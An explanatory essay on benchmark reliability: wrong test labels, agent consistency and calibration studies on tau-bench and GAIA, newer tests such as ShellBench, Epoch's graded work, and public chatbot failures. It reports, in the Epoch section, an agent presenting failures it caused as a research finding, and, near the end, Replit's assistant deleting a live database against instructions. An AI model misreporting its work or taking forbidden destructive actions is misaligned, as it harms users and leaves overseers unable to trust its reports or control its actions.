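Benchmarks measure accuracy by comparing a network's answers with the labels of a test set. Some of those labels are wrong, and auditors have estimated how many. Other researchers have tested AI agents repeatedly on the same tasks or graded them on real work. This evidence is closer to practice than controlled experiments are, but it seldom shows why a system fails. Outsiders who study a commercial model usually can't see its training data, let alone change it and retrain the model.

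### Wrong labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a network to pick out the suspicious ones:

1. A network that had not trained on a given test example produced a probability for each class.
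2. From these probabilities, an algorithm called confident learning estimated how often each true class receives each wrong label, and therefore how many labels are wrong in total.
3. The algorithm ranked the examples by the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other label. A picture labelled "cheetah" that gets 0.1 for cheetah and 0.8 for tiger scores −0.7. The algorithm flagged the lowest scores, up to the estimated number of errors.
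4. Five online workers looked at each flagged example, or at each one in a random sample for the two largest datasets. The example counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the recorded label.

The workers confirmed about half of the flagged examples as errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten test sets were wrong.

| Test set | Contents | Wrong labels | Largest possible distortion of one model's lead over another |
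|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% | 0.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% | 1.1 points |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% | 5.8 points |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% | 11.7 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% | 11.7 points |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% | 20.2 points |

(The last column is twice the error rate. On a mislabelled example, one model can match the wrong label while the other gives the right answer, which moves the difference between them by two examples.)

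These rates are minimums, because the method misses errors that don't show up in the network's predictions. Experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the algorithm had not flagged and found a problem with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues estimate from this that nearly 20% of ImageNet's test labels have something wrong with them. But in more than half of the problem cases among the unflagged pictures, the label was incomplete rather than false, because the picture showed the recorded object along with another one. The experts judged that roughly 5% of all the pictures had one specific label that was clearly better than the recorded one.

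### Whether correcting the labels changes the ranking

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 trained models on ImageNet as a whole, and removing the label errors left the models' ranking largely unchanged. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so the actual distortion is much smaller than the worst case in the table.

The order of the networks changed when they were scored only on the 1,428 pictures for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-large, a big and accurate network, ranked first on the original labels of these pictures and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last place to first. The same pattern appeared among 13 models for CIFAR-10.

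Some reversal is unavoidable, because a model that matches the wrong label for a picture cannot also match the right one. The way the pictures were chosen probably adds to the reversal. A ResNet-50 supplied the probabilities for flagging ImageNet pictures, and a picture entered this group only if the workers preferred the class the algorithm had suggested from them. A ResNet-50 was therefore almost certain to do well on the corrected labels, and it rose from 20th place to 2nd. ResNet-18 has a similar design and may have benefited too. A fairer comparison would use errors people had found without a network's help, but the experts' sample of unflagged pictures contained only about 32 suitable ones.

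Northcutt and colleagues then asked how common such pictures would have to be before the overall ranking changed. If they make up a share $N$ of the test set, a model's accuracy on correct labels is

$$A(N)=N\,A_{\text{mislabelled}}+(1-N)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

In ImageNet, $N$, the share of mislabelled pictures, is 2.9%, excluding pictures with no single agreed label. The researchers raised it by discarding correctly labelled pictures at random, and ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 when it reached about 9%. At that share, ResNet-18 would need a lead of about ten points on the mislabelled pictures to offset each point by which it trails on the others.

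They conclude that smaller models may be the better choice where labels are noisy. This goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which only increased the share of the same 1,428 pictures. A hospital's or a shop's dataset would contain different errors. Their advice to correct the test labels before choosing a model is much safer, and it applies even if the budget only covers cheap training labels.

Northcutt and colleagues give three possible explanations for the reversal. Large networks may have learned the errors in their training data, developers may have tuned them until they matched the wrong labels used for evaluation, or large networks may be more sensitive to the change in label frequencies that correction brings. Retraining the same networks on corrected data would help separate these explanations, but the researchers leave that to future work.

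### How a wrong answer key makes a good model look overconfident

Errors in a benchmark can distort trust measures more than they distort rankings. The clearest example is τ-bench, which tests an AI agent as a customer-service representative for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders, and it succeeds if the final database matches the expected one. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong expected outcomes and ambiguous instructions.

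An agent that solves 90% of the tasks correctly and states a confidence of 0.9 each time has an expected calibration error of zero. Errors in the answer key can make the same agent appear overconfident without any change in its behaviour. If the key rejects correct solutions to 12 of the 50 tasks, measured accuracy falls to 0.9 × 38/50 = 68%, and the agent appears overconfident by 22 percentage points. If the key rejects correct solutions to all 24 faulty tasks, the apparent overconfidence rises to 43 points.

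Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks. All the agents were more accurate on the sound tasks. Predictability, their term for the quality of an agent's confidence, improved in almost every case, mostly through better calibration. Safety also improved, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

The formulas make this pattern plausible. Robustness is a ratio of two accuracies, and a bad key that lowers both by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. A task that no correct solution can pass produces a failure in every run, which counts as perfect consistency. Auditing the answer key therefore matters most for calibration, and errors in the key may account for some of the overconfidence reported on an unaudited benchmark.

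### Testing 15 models for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 sound τ-bench tasks in a larger study of agent reliability. They also used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They argue that benchmarks measure capability but leave reliability largely unmeasured, and also cite Vendrow and colleagues (2025) for this conclusion.

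Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then varied the conditions in three ways:

- **Instructions.** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typing errors and sentence fragments.
- **Faults.** A program made some tool calls fail with timeouts, server errors and similar problems.
- **Data formats.** Field names, dates and times changed form, so that a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

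After finishing a task, the agent also rated its confidence that it had succeeded. This rating is generated text, unlike the probabilities that an image classifier computes.

#### The formulas for consistency and robustness

Outcome consistency, as before, is the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. Prompt robustness is accuracy on the rewritten instructions divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1.

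Two agents that each attempt ten tasks five times can both succeed in 80% of the runs but differ in consistency. If the first solves the same eight tasks every time and never solves the other two, its consistency is 1. If the second solves each task in four runs out of five, its consistency is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. A user of the first agent can learn which two tasks not to give it, while a user of the second has to check every result.

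Consistency is less independent of accuracy than it may look. If every run of every task succeeds with the same probability $q$, the expected score over five runs is

$$(2q-1)^2+\frac{4q(1-q)}{5}$$

This gives 0.71 for $q=0.1$, 0.20 for $q=0.5$ and 0.71 for $q=0.9$. An agent would seem to become less consistent as it improved from 10% to 50%, then more consistent as it improved from 50% to 90%.

#### What improved and what did not

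Over the 24 months that the models span, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out that other differences between the benchmarks explain the result.

The overall score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The predictability score is 1 minus the Brier score, and it tends to increase with accuracy. If an agent always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, its predictability score would rise from 0.75 to 0.91 when its accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, even though it got no better at recognising its mistakes. Some of the small overall gain may therefore just reflect higher accuracy.

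**Consistency** stayed low to moderate. Even the recent models often failed tasks they had solved in another run. Agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but carried them out in different orders. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Under the formula, some small models may also score higher because they fail the same hard tasks every time. Comparing consistency only on tasks that both models can sometimes solve would show how much this affects the scores.

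**Robustness** depended on the kind of change. Most models handled faults and altered data formats well, but many lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues find it surprising that models handled real technical failures better than rewording.

This may be partly because few of the faults reached the agents. According to the published pseudocode, a fault begins in 20% of tool calls, but the program then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail for only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of faults, so the agent receives an error in about 2% of its calls. In about four out of five tasks with ten calls, it would receive no errors. A high score for fault robustness under such mild conditions is weak evidence that an agent handles faults well.

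The rewritten instructions were also not always equally hard. For example, one question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions both France and Paris, which removes most of the reasoning.

Calibration was particularly good in Anthropic's models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it declined in some of the newest models.

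Errors in GAIA's answer key might account for some of the decline, since the researchers removed faulty tasks only from τ-bench. If a key rejects 3% of correct answers at random, a model with 50% accuracy and a true AUROC of 0.9 has a measured AUROC of 0.89, because nearly all its recorded failures are real. A model with 95% accuracy and the same true AUROC has a measured AUROC of only 0.75, because more than a third of its recorded failures are correct answers. The more accurate model appears worse at recognising its mistakes because it makes so few. The published comparison doesn't show whether this happened, but an audit of GAIA like the one of τ-bench would.

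**Safety** improved too. The newest models broke fewer of the rules of τ-bench, such as verifying a customer's identity, and incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation. The safety score is

$$1-P(\text{violation})\times\text{average severity of violations}$$

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits one of the gravest violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, while one that breaks minor rules in 8% of tasks scores 0.98. Most companies would prefer the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because averages hide rare disasters, and the example shows that the same difficulty exists within the safety score itself.

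The researchers suspect that developers deliberately trained the recent models for calibration and safety, since these improved more than the other qualities. They can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. They also can't connect any model's weaknesses to errors in its training data.

#### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

A model that is always right is also consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating complete confidence. One could therefore argue that developers should pursue only accuracy, since reliability would follow.

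Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds for a perfectly accurate model, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also expect new benchmarks to get harder as models improve, so that models will always fail on some tasks.

The accuracy a system needs depends on its use. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. For an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day, that means between ten failures a day and one every ten days. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that range. They concede that reliability would reach 100% within about three years if its trend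 continued linearly, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before.

The reply is convincing for the models tested, but it is a practical argument for separate measures. A user may reasonably care about little besides accuracy if an agent makes only harmless mistakes or a person reviews all of its work.

#### Limits of the study

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and 26 tasks are very few. If an agent solves 20 of them with the original instructions and 18 with the rewritten ones, its prompt robustness falls from 1 to 0.9. Using a language model to judge safety introduces its own errors. The choice of measures and weights is partly subjective, although *New Paper* notes that the team fixed its list of measures before running the experiments.

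Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero wherever they could, which makes a language model always choose its most probable next word. (This setting is unrelated to temperature scaling.) Agents in use often run at higher temperatures, so their behavior may vary more. Models that reason at length before answering don't offer this control, so the researchers left them at their default settings. Differences in consistency between those models and the others may therefore be partly due to the settings.

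### Repeated attempts by newer models

Some comparable figures are available for stronger models released since. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports.

The share of questions answered correctly on all five attempts, here 62.5%, is a stricter measure than accuracy, but it doesn't determine consistency. If the model failed the other 37.5% of questions every time, its average accuracy would also be 62.5% and its consistency would be perfect. If it missed each of them only once in five attempts, its accuracy would be 92.5% and its consistency would be 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.36 = 0.76. Publishing the average accuracy beside the all-five figure would considerably narrow the range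 of possible consistency values.

ShellBench, a newer test of everyday tasks involving email, calendars and receipts, ran each task three times. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* summarises a TechCrunch report on the results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement, so checking only the result would have missed these failures.

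Failures also clustered in particular situations. Agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3%. Models from several companies may fail at the same task because their training data share gaps, or because the relevant fact is unusually hard to notice in that task. The failure rates cannot show which explanation applies.

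A model's score also depends on the software around it. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment called Pi, but worse in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Rabanser and colleagues used one software setup per benchmark and list this as a limitation, which the ShellBench results suggest is serious. The ranking of models may change with the setup, even when the models and their training data stay the same.

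### Benchmark standing and graded work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing charts. Graders score the models' work against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

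*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the first round with an average of 65%, but no result was good enough to use without revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. To a reader who did not know about the limit, the data would have appeared to support that conclusion.

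A second round tested six models, including newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The rubric score gives partial credit, so it differs from classifier accuracy and makes an unfinished job look nearly done. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 20 requirements would meet all 20 only about 12% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows how a model can score 90% and still produce very little acceptable work.

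The tasks come from one organisation with its own house style, so the same models might do better or worse elsewhere. The set also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models already do well keeps the average low, so a flat score over time would not prove a lack of progress.

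The grades also don't show why the models fell short, because each grade reflects the combined effects of training data, training methods and model design.

### Failures in public use

Rabanser and colleagues collect several failures of systems in public use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Such cases show that the problem is real, but it is hard to derive a failure rate from them.

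The best documented case involved a chatbot on Air Canada's website. It told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling if he applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy excluded such refunds. The customer bought a full-price ticket to attend a funeral, and when the airline refused the refund, he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

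The incident can't show that the chatbot's confidence did not match its accuracy, though Rabanser and colleagues may be right that a reliability test would have revealed a mismatch. A chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 and has a confidence of 0.99 is perfectly calibrated, but it will still mislead one customer in every hundred. Checking this chatbot's calibration would require its confidence and the correct answer for a large sample of conversations, including the uneventful ones that nobody reported.

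The cause is equally uncertain. The chatbot might have learned a wrong rule from its training data, misread a correct page or invented the policy. Each of these problems needs a different fix, but the tribunal had to decide only who was responsible.

A company can sometimes reduce a failure without knowing its cause. Soon after Microsoft released a preview of its Bing chatbot in 2023, users found that in long conversations it became argumentative, declared its love and defended invented facts. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Its choice of remedy suggests that the behaviour depended on length, so a test of single questions would have missed it. The choice does not show whether the training text, the later training or the software around the model caused it.
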